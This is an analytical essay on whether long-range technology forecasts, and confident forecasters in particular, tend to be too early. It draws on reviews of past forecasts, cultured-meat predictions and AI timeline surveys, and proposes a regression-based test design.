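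With a limit of three times the forecast wait, those years would be 2032, 2037 and 2065, and all three cases would still be open today. Either multiple is defensible, but a critic of nanotechnology choosing now would prefer two, and a supporter would prefer three. The grader should therefore choose the multiple before looking at outcomes and apply it to every technology in the sample.

Better still, a forecast's supporters and sceptics could agree on the terms for judging it. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that rival schools of thought negotiate reputational bets, with scorecards to encourage the losers to honour them. For nanotechnology, the two sides would have to agree on what a machine must build to count as an assembler and on the year in which the supporters would concede.

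A cut-off also favours old forecasts, since recent ones haven't had time to reach it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* defends using old examples for a similar reason, arguing that forecasts about transformative technologies become less ambiguous with age. The drawback is that old forecasts may rely on methods that nobody uses now.

A closed case stays in the data. In a count of early and late forecasts, it belongs in a separate group, "early by more than the forecast wait, or never". In a Kaplan–Meier calculation, it remains censored at the last year the grader checked. If somebody builds an assembler in 2040, Yudkowsky's forecast will get a signed error of +30 years but will still have missed the cut-off.

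## What large reviews of past forecasts found about timing

Two large reviews that measured timing found that forecasters predicted dates that were too late about as often as too early. But one of them, by Mullins, left out 187 of the 435 forecasts she checked because they had not come true, and counting them changes the result considerably. The even split therefore does not show that futurists' reputation for being early is undeserved. Other reviews recorded only whether forecasts came true, so we can learn little about timing from their success rates.

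### The Bryce review

Open Philanthropy gave Mullins's team at Bryce Space and Technology, an American analytics firm, 17 documents it had chosen for their rigour and their relevance to its own work. The team dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 appeared between 1964 and 2000 and came from bodies such as the United Nations, NASA, the OECD and the Club of Rome. They contained 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and the team established the outcomes of 435. Only 128 of these were about technology, while 135 were about population, 91 about the economy, and the rest about energy, natural resources and the environment.

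Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. In most cases, success meant that the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the forecast date. The table covers the five methods with more than ten forecasts each. The fourth column counts every event that had happened by 2018, however far from the forecast date. The last column leaves out the 12 outliers.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event had happened by 2018 | Mean signed error |
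|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 68% | +0.6 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 70% | −0.4 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% | −1.4 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 52% | −0.8 years |
| Expert judgement | 61 | 16% | 36% | −6.3 years |

The success rate stayed between 33% and 36% at all time horizons. It varied more by subject, from 41% for forecasts about population and 37% for technology to 18% for the economy. About half of the economic forecasts came from gaming and scenarios, methods that did poorly in general, which may explain part of the low success rate for economic forecasts.

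Mullins concluded that forecasts based on quantitative trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap as large as the one she found would occur by chance in only about one in 10,000 samples. But that calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, and each method's forecasts came from very few documents. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study for RAND. Nearly all the quantitative forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%.

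NASA's *Outlook for Space* was the best of the three. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls from 48% to 37%, about the same as the rate for models. Almost four-fifths of its forecasts also needed moderate interpretation, a larger share than in any other document. The comparison is therefore largely between one RAND report and a handful of trend studies, and the gap may be due more to those particular documents than to the methods.

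Mullins also looked for a formula that would predict timing errors from attributes such as method, subject, horizon and place of origin. No combination of up to four attributes met her standard of explaining at least 80% of the variation. That standard is demanding for a few broad categories, so she could have missed a modest but real tendency for some kinds of forecast to be early.

### Where the even split comes from

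Mullins based her finding that forecasts were equally likely to be early or late on the 236 fulfilled forecasts that remained after she removed 12 outliers. When she plotted their signed errors against their horizons, the points were spread about evenly on both sides of zero. Combining her averages for the different methods gives a mean signed error of −1.0 years and a mean absolute error of 6.1 years. With the outliers included, the mean signed error is −1.8 years. Among fulfilled forecasts alone, the predicted dates were therefore slightly late on average.

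In an appendix, she explains that she left unfulfilled forecasts, which made up 187 of the 283 failures, out of this part of the analysis. The even split among fulfilled forecasts is therefore compatible with a large imbalance in the whole sample. For example, if the 248 fulfilled forecasts, including the outliers, split evenly into 124 early and 124 late, adding the 187 unfulfilled forecasts to the early ones gives 311, or 71% of the sample.

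The 71% probably overstates how many forecasts were too early, because some of the 187 can never come true late. One forecast in the sample was that the world economy would grow by an average of 3.5% a year from 1990 to 2000. If growth fell short, it could no longer come true. Mullins's rules date a fulfilled forecast of this kind to the last year of the period, so its timing error is zero, and a failed one has no date. The rules are similar for forecasts that a situation would stay the same.

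Such forecasts can appear in the timing data as having zero error, but never as early or late. They may help to explain why the median error was zero for models, scenarios and qualitative trends. Mullins doesn't report how many there were, so readers can't calculate the true share of early forecasts from her published figures.

The expert forecasts are the only large group whose predicted dates seem to have been clearly too late. The 19 forecasts that came true, excluding outliers, did so a median of six years before the predicted date. This probably overstates the experts' caution, because several developments on RAND's list seem to have existed before 1964.

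The other 39 expert forecasts had not come true by 2018. No forecast in the data was for more than 36 years ahead, so RAND's 1964 forecasts were all for 2000 or earlier, and at least 38 of the 39 were 18 or more years overdue. Even if all 39 events had happened the day after the grading, the median error of the 61 expert forecasts would have been at least +18 years. The experts' dates were probably too early by more than any other group's, unless most of the missing events never happen, even though they look the latest when only fulfilled forecasts are counted.

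### The earlier studies of technology forecasts

A 2013 article by Fye, Mullins and colleagues had already found the same even split, with forecasters as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. The article grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense that covered only technology. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts the article's sample at 310 verified forecasts.

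This result is more relevant to futurists than the 2018 one because it doesn't include forecasts of population and economic growth. It probably has the same weakness, though, because Mullins used statistical tests the team had developed in earlier studies. The split would be good evidence of balance only if few of the 310 forecasts were unfulfilled.

The two studies found different success rates for long-range forecasts. According to Kott and Perconti, 38% to 39% of the forecasts that Fye and colleagues graded succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% succeeded beyond ten years. The 14% figure excludes horizons above 20 years, which Fye's team treated as outliers. In the 2018 review, long-range forecasts succeeded more than twice as often. Its wider range of subjects doesn't explain the difference, since its technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time.

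The choice of documents may explain the difference. According to New Space Economy, when the team enlarged its first study in 2012, it extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by academics, companies, governments and others, and verified 1,055 of the forecasts. Short-range forecasts again did better than long-range ones. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, picked a few documents, partly for their analytical rigour. Its sample may therefore show how well careful institutions can forecast over long horizons, while the earlier studies are more representative of ordinary technology forecasts.

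Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This would fit the idea that futurists are right about the technology and wrong about the date. They concluded this about experts because expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events had happened. That number could be high just because the sample contained many expert forecasts, so the share of expert forecasts whose events happened is more informative.

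In the 2018 data, by contrast, only 36% of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 68% of the quantitative ones. Nearly all of those expert forecasts came from a single RAND study, so they can't refute the earlier result. But the earlier result and the 2018 data together don't support the general claim that experts can reliably predict whether something will happen but not when.

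### Reviews that counted hits

Other reviews of long-range forecasts report much higher success rates, largely because they measured something easier to predict than timing. The table compares them with the two reviews that measured timing.

| Review | Sample | Horizon | What counted as success | Result | Measured timing errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 310 technology forecasts | Up to about 20 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond | Yes |
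| Mullins | 435 forecasts on six subjects | 10 to 36 years | Event within 30% of the horizon, or in the stated range | 35% | Yes |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts of military technology | 20 to 30 years | Technology ready by 2020, with part marks | Average score of 0.76 | No |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 years | Correct about whether it would happen by 2011 | 13 of 18 | No |

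Kott and Perconti took their forecasts from five very different sources, including a magazine article, a report for a defence think tank and a war novel by a US Army intelligence officer. They contrast their average of 0.76 with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, and consider the gap evidence that long-range forecasting can be accurate. Part of the gap comes from differences in grading. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist by 2020, and the weapon was ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would have passed the forecast because they checked only whether the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would have failed it because the weapon was ready 15 years before the predicted date, outside their 30% window of about 2012 to 2027.

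A single deadline can still help show whether a forecast was too early or too late. A forecast that a technology will exist by 2020 is too early only if the technology doesn't exist by then. Kott and Perconti judged 66 of the 81 forecasts at least half true. By that standard, those 66 were on time or too late, and at most 15 were too early, some of which may never come true. This is the best evidence in these reviews that serious forecasters of advanced technology are not always too early.

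That evidence has two limits. The criterion was lenient, and far more forecasts might have counted as too early under a stricter one, such as routine use by armies. The sample also included forecasts that something would not happen. The novelist expected high-power lasers on combat aircraft, while the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, another of the five, expected no ground or air platform to carry laser weapons. A forecast like O'Hanlon's raises the average score if the technology fails to appear, so the average doesn't measure the accuracy of enthusiasts alone.

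The Delphi study is even less informative about dates. As Kott and Perconti describe it, forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and expected nine to happen and nine not to. By 2011, 13 of the 18 forecasts (72%) had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin for each would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the result is better than guessing, but not by much. The success rate doesn't show whether the forecasters tended to be early or late, because it doesn't separate the five mistakes by type. If an expected development didn't happen, the forecast was either too early or would never come true. If an unexpected one did happen, the forecast was too late.

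Kott and Perconti also mention TechCast, a project that forecast when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its annual checks gave an average variation of +3 to −1 years for forecasts ten years ahead. These errors are much smaller than those in the other reviews, and if plus means that adoption came later than forecast, the forecasts leaned slightly early. But adoption levels apparently came from expert opinion, so a grader's estimate of when a product passed 30% could vary by several years.

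Three reviews found that forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than other forecasts. In the military review, forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles scored 0.65. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest. The panel in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* considered about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed this to trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

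A futurist who wrote mainly about computers may therefore seem to have better judgement than an equally careful one who wrote about rockets. Any comparison of confident and hesitant forecasters has to match them by field as well as by how far ahead they forecast.

### Forecasts missing from the reviews

Most of the forecasts in these reviews are unlike the ones that gave futurists their reputation. The 2018 documents, which include a UN study of urban and rural population and a UN forecast for agriculture, came mostly from institutions that wanted to plan ahead, and few were about technologies that other people thought impossible. Even RAND's 1964 study surveyed panels of specialists. A finding that such forecasts are balanced wouldn't show that forecasts by advocates of molecular machines or Moon bases are balanced too.

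The reviews also left out many forecasts that expressed doubt. Mullins's team excluded most of the forecasts in NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology*, many of them because they were vague, hedged, or described only what was possible. The final data also contained no forecasts that something would not happen before a given date, so this kind of sceptical view is missing too.

Kott and Perconti likewise ignored O'Hanlon's long discussions of uncertainty. They refused to rank their five sources, partly because a ranking would have been unfair to authors who had hedged. Hardly any of the forecasts in these reviews has a usable record of how confident the forecaster was.

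Reviews that start from published forecasts also leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because failing to foresee a weapon can do as much harm as expecting one that never comes. If an invention arrives in 2010 and the experts of 1990 never mentioned it, there is no forecast to grade as too late. Such reviews will therefore tend to undercount cases in which experts underestimated how soon a technology would arrive.

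### Cultured meat

Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells instead of raising and slaughtering animals, is closer to the kind of technology futurists are known for predicting. For *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dullaghan assembled 273 public predictions. Journalists at Mother Jones had collected 186 of them in 2021, mostly from cultured-meat companies and a few researchers. Another 11 came from a collection by the charity evaluator ACE, and Dullaghan found the other 76 himself.

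*Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, initially counted 84 resolved predictions about cultured meat being on sale. Nine were correct and 75 were wrong, and another 40 that were due by the end of the year looked likely to fail. An update counted 90 resolved predictions, of which 10 were correct. All 80 failures had expected more cultured meat on the market than there was.

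The direction of the error is much clearer in the cultured-meat forecasts than in the large reviews. Of the cultured-meat forecasts that had come due, 89% had failed, and all of the failures were too early. In Mullins's sample, 43% of the events had not happened, although she graded most of them long after their forecast dates. A reader in 2021 would have been right to distrust the dates that cultured-meat companies were giving.

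A single obstacle, such as the cost of the liquid in which the cells grow, could have delayed nearly all of the products, so the 80 failures are not independent tests. The pandemic may also have set back products that were due in 2020 or soon after. And a forecast that a product will be on sale by a certain year can be wrong only by being too early. When Dullaghan first counted, 189 of the 273 predictions were unresolved, and those with the most distant dates could still turn out to be too pessimistic.

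Most of the forecasters were also selling something. A start-up that tells investors its product is five years away can raise money more easily than one that says twenty-five, and the money may bring the product closer. Its published date may therefore be a target, or the earliest date it can defend, while its engineers privately expect a later one. The dataset is good evidence of what companies announce, but not of how early enthusiasts with no financial stake would have been.

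Rethink Priorities estimated in its own 2022 forecast that cultured meat production would remain limited through 2050. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, considers the method sound but the result misleadingly pessimistic. He objects that the forecast leaves out luxury products and might discourage funding prematurely, even though input costs are falling and luxury markets are emerging. He accepts that mass production by 2050 is uncertain.

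The 2022 forecast and the companies' announcements can both be partly right. A restaurant selling small portions at high prices would fulfil a prediction that cultured meat would be on sale, but it would add little to total production.

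## Testing whether the most confident forecasters are early

Nearly all the cultured-meat predictions that Dullaghan could grade were too early. Nobody recorded how confident each forecaster was, so we can't tell from those predictions whether confidence was related to the error. A test has to compare confident forecasters with less confident ones, and a badly chosen measure of confidence can determine the result regardless of what happened.

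### A nearly circular test

The most obvious measure of confidence is the probability a forecaster gives to a technology arriving by some fixed year. Suppose that in 1990 three people forecast when the same invention would arrive. Each was certain it would come and gave a bell curve of dates with a standard deviation of 12 years, so they were equally sure of the year and differed only in their median dates.

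| Median date | Probability of arrival by 2030 | Signed error if it arrives in 2015 | If it arrives in 2030 | If it arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 84% | −3 years | +12 years | +32 years |
| 2030 | 50% | −15 years | 0 years | +20 years |
| 2042 | 16% | −27 years | −12 years | +8 years |

The person who gave 84% has the highest signed error in every column. If the invention arrives in 2015, all three forecasts are late, but hers is the least late. A grader who called her the most confident would find that greater confidence goes with earlier forecasts no matter when the invention arrived, because her high probability and her early median express the same belief. Grading forecasts of many different events weakens this link but doesn't eliminate it.

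To avoid this problem, the grader needs the probability that the technology will ever arrive and, separately, the date the forecaster expects if it does. The year by which a forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival is not enough because it combines the two, as in the example of Hanna and Tomas, the hypothetical fusion forecasters.

Measuring confidence in the date has a milder version of the same problem. People give narrower ranges for nearer events, so measuring confidence by the width of the range in years tends to label short-range forecasts as confident. The ratio of the longest wait to the shortest is a fairer measure. Someone writing in 2026 who gives a range of 2030 to 2034 expects to wait between four and eight years, and someone who gives 2066 to 2106 expects to wait between 40 and 80. The second range is ten times as wide as the first, but both have a ratio of 2. Hanna's 80% range,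 from 2038 to 2120, has a ratio of almost 8.

### Why extreme dates tend to miss

An unusually early date will probably prove too early even if the forecaster has no bias at all. Suppose the true arrival dates of some class of technologies vary around a mean m with variance t². A raw forecast F equals the true date T plus noise with variance s², and the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with the true date. The forecasts then have a variance of t² + s², but only t² of it reflects real differences between technologies. If both the dates and the noise follow bell curves, the expected arrival date for a given forecast is

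E(T | F) = m + r(F − m), where r = t² / (t² + s²).

Subtracting F gives the expected signed timing error:

E(T − F | F) = (1 − r)(m − F).

With a mean of 2060 and t and s both equal to 20 years, r is 0.5. If the raw forecast for a technology is 2030, its expected arrival date is 2045, so the forecast is 15 years early on average. The true date has a standard deviation of about 14 years around 2045, so the forecast has an 86% chance of being early. Technologies with forecasts as early as 2030 usually do arrive sooner than most, but noise has also made them look closer than they are.

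By the same formula, a raw forecast of 2090 is about 15 years too late, and the average error across all the forecasts is zero. The formula therefore explains why the earliest dates tend to be too early, but it has no term for confidence. Confidence matters only if it affects how forecasters adjust for the noise before they publish.

A forecaster who knows how noisy her guesses are can move them toward the mean before publishing. If the mean is 2060 and she moves each guess halfway, she publishes 2045 when her raw guess is 2030, and she publishes 2030 only when her raw guess is 2000. For each date she publishes, the technologies arrive on that date on average, so her earliest forecasts are no more biased than the others. A reader who didn't know she had already done this and moved her 2045 forecast halfway to the mean again would get 2052.5, which is seven and a half years too late on average.

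Most people probably allow for some of the noise. If a forecaster keeps a share k of the distance between her raw guess and the mean, a straight line fitted to arrival dates against published dates has a slope of r/k. In this example, publishing the raw guess (k = 1) gives a slope of 0.5, and allowing fully for the noise (k = 0.5) gives a slope of 1. A slope above 1 would mean that her dates weren't extreme enough. Something similar can happen when forecasts are averaged, because each person has hedged against errors that partly cancel out. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, used an algorithm to "extremise" its forecasts, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. Those forecasts were probabilities of political and economic events, but the same reasoning applies to dates. A grader therefore has to estimate the slope rather than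 assume that every early date needs a correction.

An overconfident forecaster treats a noisy guess as if it were accurate, which makes his early dates too early and his late dates too late. Confident forecasters will be early in general only if their raw dates also tend to fall before the mean, so anyone who claims they are early must explain why confident people would tend to guess early dates.

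### Optimists who enter a field

One possible reason is that people who expect a technology soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this argument to AI. When someone expects AI to arrive depends partly on what they know and partly on their temperament and general views about progress. People whose temperament makes them expect AI soon are more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

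The bias can be large even if people's first guesses are right on average. Suppose a technology will arrive in 2060 and the public's guesses vary around that date with a standard deviation of 20 years. Suppose also that everyone who expects it before 2050, about 31% of people, enters the field. Without anyone changing their opinion, the average guess is then 2037 inside the field, which is 23 years too early, and 2070 outside it, which is ten years too late.

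AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found differences between groups in the expected direction among public statements made since 2000. Each predicted date is roughly the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI would more likely than not exist.

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
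| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers' median forecast was about two decades earlier than other AI researchers'. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by only about five years, but the least optimistic differed by at least sixty. The medians for futurists and for "others" are based on six statements each, so they could easily have been decades earlier or later. The statements were also made over a span of at least 12 years, which may explain part of the gaps between groups.

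Expertise could also explain the gap. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know something that other researchers don't, in which case the outsiders are wrong. AI Impacts concedes that this is hard to rule out. It suggests that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps, since expertise could make forecasts earlier or later and few other reasons would make insiders more cautious. That upper limit is weak, because the bias could be larger than the gap if knowing the obstacles does make experts more cautious. A better way to separate the two explanations would be to ask students for their dates before they choose a field and again ten years later. If selection explains the gap, future AGI researchers would already give earlier dates as students, whereas if expertise explains it, their dates would move earlier as they learned.

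Published forecasts also leave out experts who don't volunteer a prediction. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Sotala compares published forecasts with a 1973 poll of people working in or around AI. Of the 63 who answered, 26 expected adult-level AI to take more than 50 years, and only 17 expected it within 20. These answers were much more cautious than the published forecasts. Sotala treats the poll as a single data point, but it suggests that the experts the public hears from expect AI sooner than their colleagues do.

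The closest thing to a direct test of confidence comes from two large Delphi surveys, in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found that the more knowledgeable experts considered themselves, the more optimistic they were. Among those with the highest self-ratings, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the field and to their underestimating how hard it is to build and spread an innovation. The optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. That fits the explanation about underestimating difficulty, because a modest innovation may be easy to invent but hard to get thousands of firms to adopt.

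Self-rated knowledge seems to go together with confidence in a forecast, though the two aren't the same. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts were more overconfident about studies they knew well, and knowing more about the topic didn't improve their forecasts. A more serious problem is that Tichy published only nine years after the German survey and four after the Austrian one. Few long-range forecasts could have been checked by then, so his result mostly shows that self-rated top experts were more optimistic than other experts, not that their dates were too early.

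*Past speculations of the future* (Doos, 2016), a review of health technology forecasting, cites Tichy's finding alongside research suggesting that expertise makes forecasts more accurate. These can both be true. Suppose an expert's timing errors on three forecasts are +3, +4 and +5 years and a novice's are −12, 0 and +12, where a plus sign means the forecast date was too early. The expert misses by an average of four years and the novice by eight, but the expert's forecasts are four years too early on average, while the novice's early and late errors cancel out.

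### The Media Lab

The impression that visionaries are right but early comes largely from computing. Gwern's essay *Timing Technology* revisits Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, which recorded what its researchers were building and what they expected to follow. Gwern thinks their expectations were "remarkably accurate". Much of what they described, from broadband to the effects of pocket-sized computers, was part of ordinary life by the 1990s and 2000s. But many of the people in the book had the right idea a few years too soon, and hardly any of them got rich from it, while others did.

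Smartphones are one of Gwern's main examples. General Magic was already pursuing small networked touchscreen devices in 1989, but such phones took off only in the mid-2000s or later, and the latecomers Apple and Google took most of the market. In a 2013 interview that Gwern quotes, one observer recalled expecting the take-off in mid-2004 and being "disappointed over and over again" before adoption suddenly soared. Video calls took longer still. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair saw a videophone, and for decades people cited it as proof that engineers didn't understand what customers wanted, but by 2012 Gwern's aunt was making video calls on an iPhone.

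People foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before screens and processors were good enough. The main obstacle was the cost of components, which no research project could have removed because it fell only after manufacturers had made billions of smartphones. Yet Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says somebody could have built his device for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. If he is right, decades of early forecasts had discouraged people so much that they were late to notice when the technology was ready.

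Gwern also suggests why researchers in a field won't correct an early date. Luckey observed that virtual reality researchers don't want to publish a paper concluding that the technology is useless for now and that they should have no jobs for 20 years. This gives insiders an incentive to state earlier dates than they believe, and the incentive would exist even if optimists were no more likely to enter the field.

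The essay has several weaknesses as evidence about confidence. One, which Gwern points out, is that people remember the ideas that eventually succeeded and forget the ones that didn't, which makes the successes look inevitable. Visions from 1988 that never came true have no famous product to remind anyone of them. Gwern also writes that the person with the right idea "either jumped the gun or was too late", but doesn't calculate timing errors for individual forecasts.

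Another reason lists of failed predecessors contain more early attempts than late ones is that many people who would have been late never start. Suppose thirty founders each plan to start the same kind of company in a different year from 1990 to 2019, and 2007 turns out to be the right moment. The 17 who start before 2007 fail because they are too early. Most of the 12 who planned to start later give up their plans once a successful company has taken the market, so they leave no bankruptcies to record. Nearly all the recorded failures are therefore of companies started before 2007, even though the founders' guesses were spread over both sides of that year.

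Gwern also does not compare the Media Lab with hesitant forecasters. He contrasts it with the sceptic Clifford Stoll, whose book *Silicon Snake Oil* disparaged the future of the internet. Stoll was a confident forecaster too, but he erred in the opposite direction.

### Overconfident pessimism

Muehlhauser, whose impression that futurists were often too early prompted this inquiry, has also described the opposite error, which he calls "overconfident pessimism". He noticed that eminent scientists, especially in computer science, would agree that the future is very hard to predict and then tell him that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. His examples include Rutherford and Wright. He suspects that such people are so absorbed in a problem's difficulties that they mistake not knowing a solution for evidence that it is far off.

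Ignorance should make a forecaster's range wider in both directions. Suppose someone's median estimate for a technology's arrival is 50 years from now, with an 80% range from 12.5 to 200 years. That median implies a 50% chance that the technology arrives within 50 years. To be 95% sure that it will take more than 50 years, with the same proportional uncertainty, they would need a median of almost 300 years. Few people who say "more than 50 years" have reasons to expect it to take that long.

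A reader objected that nobody can call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic forecasts that came true. Muehlhauser accepted this and withdrew the accusation, though he still thought overconfidence might be part of the problem. He kept the narrower charge that it is inconsistent to claim to know little about the future while setting a firm minimum on how long a technology will take. Another reader suggested a social explanation, that "fifty years off" sounds serious and sceptical and that scientists lose less prestige when a negative prediction fails than when an enthusiastic one does.

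Leaving confident pessimists out of a test would bias it towards finding that the most confident forecasters are too early. A scientist who is sure that a technology won't come for 50 years is confident about timing, but can only be wrong by being too late. The same scientist may give the technology a low chance of ever arriving. So forecasters who are most confident that a technology will arrive could tend to be too early, even if those who are most confident about the date don't.

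### Dates within a lifetime

Wishful thinking could also make enthusiasts early. The writer Kevin Kelly formulated the best-known version of this idea, the Maes–Garreau law, under which people tend to predict that favourable technologies will arrive at the latest date they could still be alive to see them. The idea goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, who collected public predictions that people would download their minds into computers and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster.

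AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested the idea on forecasts of human-level AI. If everyone predicted the technology for the year they turned 70, a 30-year-old would expect to wait 40 years and a 60-year-old 10 years, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also found little sign of the law, using a different method on an earlier version of the same data. Nobody can recheck Maes's result because the data behind it no longer exist.

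The law may still hold for mind uploading, because people who want to avoid death have a more direct reason to hope for uploading within their lifetimes than for human-level AI. The near-zero correlation also rules out only wishful thinking that depends on age. If hope made everyone's predicted date ten years earlier, regardless of age, the correlation would still be close to zero. AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which would detect that kind of bias better. This test would need to control for knowledge, since people who understand a technology well might have good reasons both to like it and to expect it soon.

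### Narrow ranges and hedgehogs

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident about the future cost and performance of technologies, and that actual values fall outside their ranges too often. This supports the idea that forecasters are too confident, but not that they are early, because the actual value can fall above or below a range that is too narrow.

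When a forecaster's range is too narrow, the true date can fall before it almost as often as after it. Suppose Hanna publishes an 80% range of 2050 to 2070 for fusion, when 2038 to 2120 would correctly describe the uncertainty. Fusion then has about a 33% chance of arriving before 2050 and about a 37% chance of arriving after 2070. Her published range would contain the true date less than a third of the time, but her forecast would be only slightly more likely to be too early than too late.

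Forecasts in other fields have been wrong in both directions. Gaskell summarises a study of 16,559 forecasts by economists at major banks and corporations. The economists were 53% sure on average that they had picked the right range for figures such as economic growth, but were right less than a quarter of the time. Some guessed too high and others too low. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that experts had expected to be right 75% of the time. Most of these experts underestimated the pandemic, whereas experts had overestimated the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

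A grader can tell overconfidence from earliness by checking whether events fall before or after the forecasters' ranges. If 40 events fall outside the ranges, overconfidence alone should put about 20 on each side, provided the ranges are centred on the median. If 30 or more fall after the range, the forecasters are probably early as well, because that would happen only about once in a thousand tries if misses on either side were equally likely. The 40 events must be independent, and the grader must include overdue ones.

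Tetlock's study of political experts, *Expert Political Judgment*, is often cited against confident forecasters. It distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many. The hedgehogs gave more extreme probabilities and were less accurate. The Optimist Daily (2012) reports Tetlock's advice to cultivate humility and a more self-critical view of the world. It also quotes the journalist Dan Gardner as saying that a modest expert who accepts uncertainty probably gives "a somewhat fair assessment of the future".

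This is a good reason to distrust very confident forecasters, but it doesn't tell us whether to move their dates earlier or later. A hedgehog whose big idea is exponential progress will probably expect inventions too soon, while one whose big idea is that bureaucracy stifles innovation will probably expect them too late. Tetlock's experts forecast politics and economics, and few of their questions resemble asking when a new technology will arrive.

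### Designing a proper test

A proper test needs many forecasts of many different events, with the following information about each.

| What to record | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Forecast wait, H | Years from the forecast to the date given, assuming that the technology arrives |
| Actual wait, W | Years from the forecast to the event, or to the grader's last check if it hasn't happened |
| Confidence in arrival, A | The stated probability that the technology will ever arrive |
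| Confidence in the date, D | The ratio of the longest to the shortest wait in the 80% range, reversed so that a higher value means more confidence |
| Field | Computing, medicine, transport and so on |

Old documents rarely state probabilities, so several readers could instead rate how confident the wording sounds, using copies with the dates removed. The readers should also not know the outcomes, because they might then rate the failed forecasts as more confident.

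The grader can then fit the regression

ln(W/H) = a + b₁A + b₂D + c·h + d·D·h + field + error,

where h is ln H minus its average over the sample, and D is also measured from its average. The left-hand side is the logarithmic timing error, which is positive for early forecasts. If b₁ is positive, forecasters who are more confident that a technology will arrive are earlier than others with the same horizon, working in the same field and equally sure of the date. For example, if A is in steps of ten percentage points and b₁ is 0.1, each extra step goes with an actual wait about 11% longer than it would otherwise be. The coefficient b₂ does the same job for confidence in the date at an average horizon.

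The other two coefficients, c and d, measure how forecasters handle noise in their guesses. If they have fully allowed for it, c is zero. If they publish raw guesses that are half noise, c is −0.5, so short-range forecasts tend to be early and long-range ones late. A negative d means that this pattern is stronger among forecasters who are surer of the date. A negative d with b₁ and b₂ both near zero would show that confident forecasters allow too little for noise but are not generally early. If the sample contained mostly short-range forecasts, leaving d out of the regression could make these forecasters look generally early.

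The controls for horizon and field matter because both affect accuracy. Fye and colleagues found an effect of horizon. In a 1976 study, George Wise sorted forecasts into 18 areas of technology, and *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that the share that proved right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area. If people who forecast computing are more confident than people who forecast housing, a comparison that ignores field would partly measure the difference in accuracy between the two fields.

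Forecasts of the same event should count as a cluster and not as independent evidence, because they all depend on a single arrival date.

The same applies to forecasts by the same person. According to Resources, some experts' 90% ranges contain the true value less than a tenth of the time, while others' can be trusted. A model that gives each forecaster their own average error would keep a few prolific ones from dominating the result. It would also allow a comparison between confident and hesitant people, which is what the claim about futurists concerns, and another between the same person's confident and hesitant forecasts. This second comparison helps to show whether confidence itself matters or whether confident people differ in some other way.

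Rowe (1996) describes an experimental design that separately measures confidence, self-rated expertise and how much people want the forecast to come true. The experiment concerned economic and political events, but a study of technology dates should record the same three things. Otherwise, researchers could attribute errors to confidence when wishful thinking caused them.

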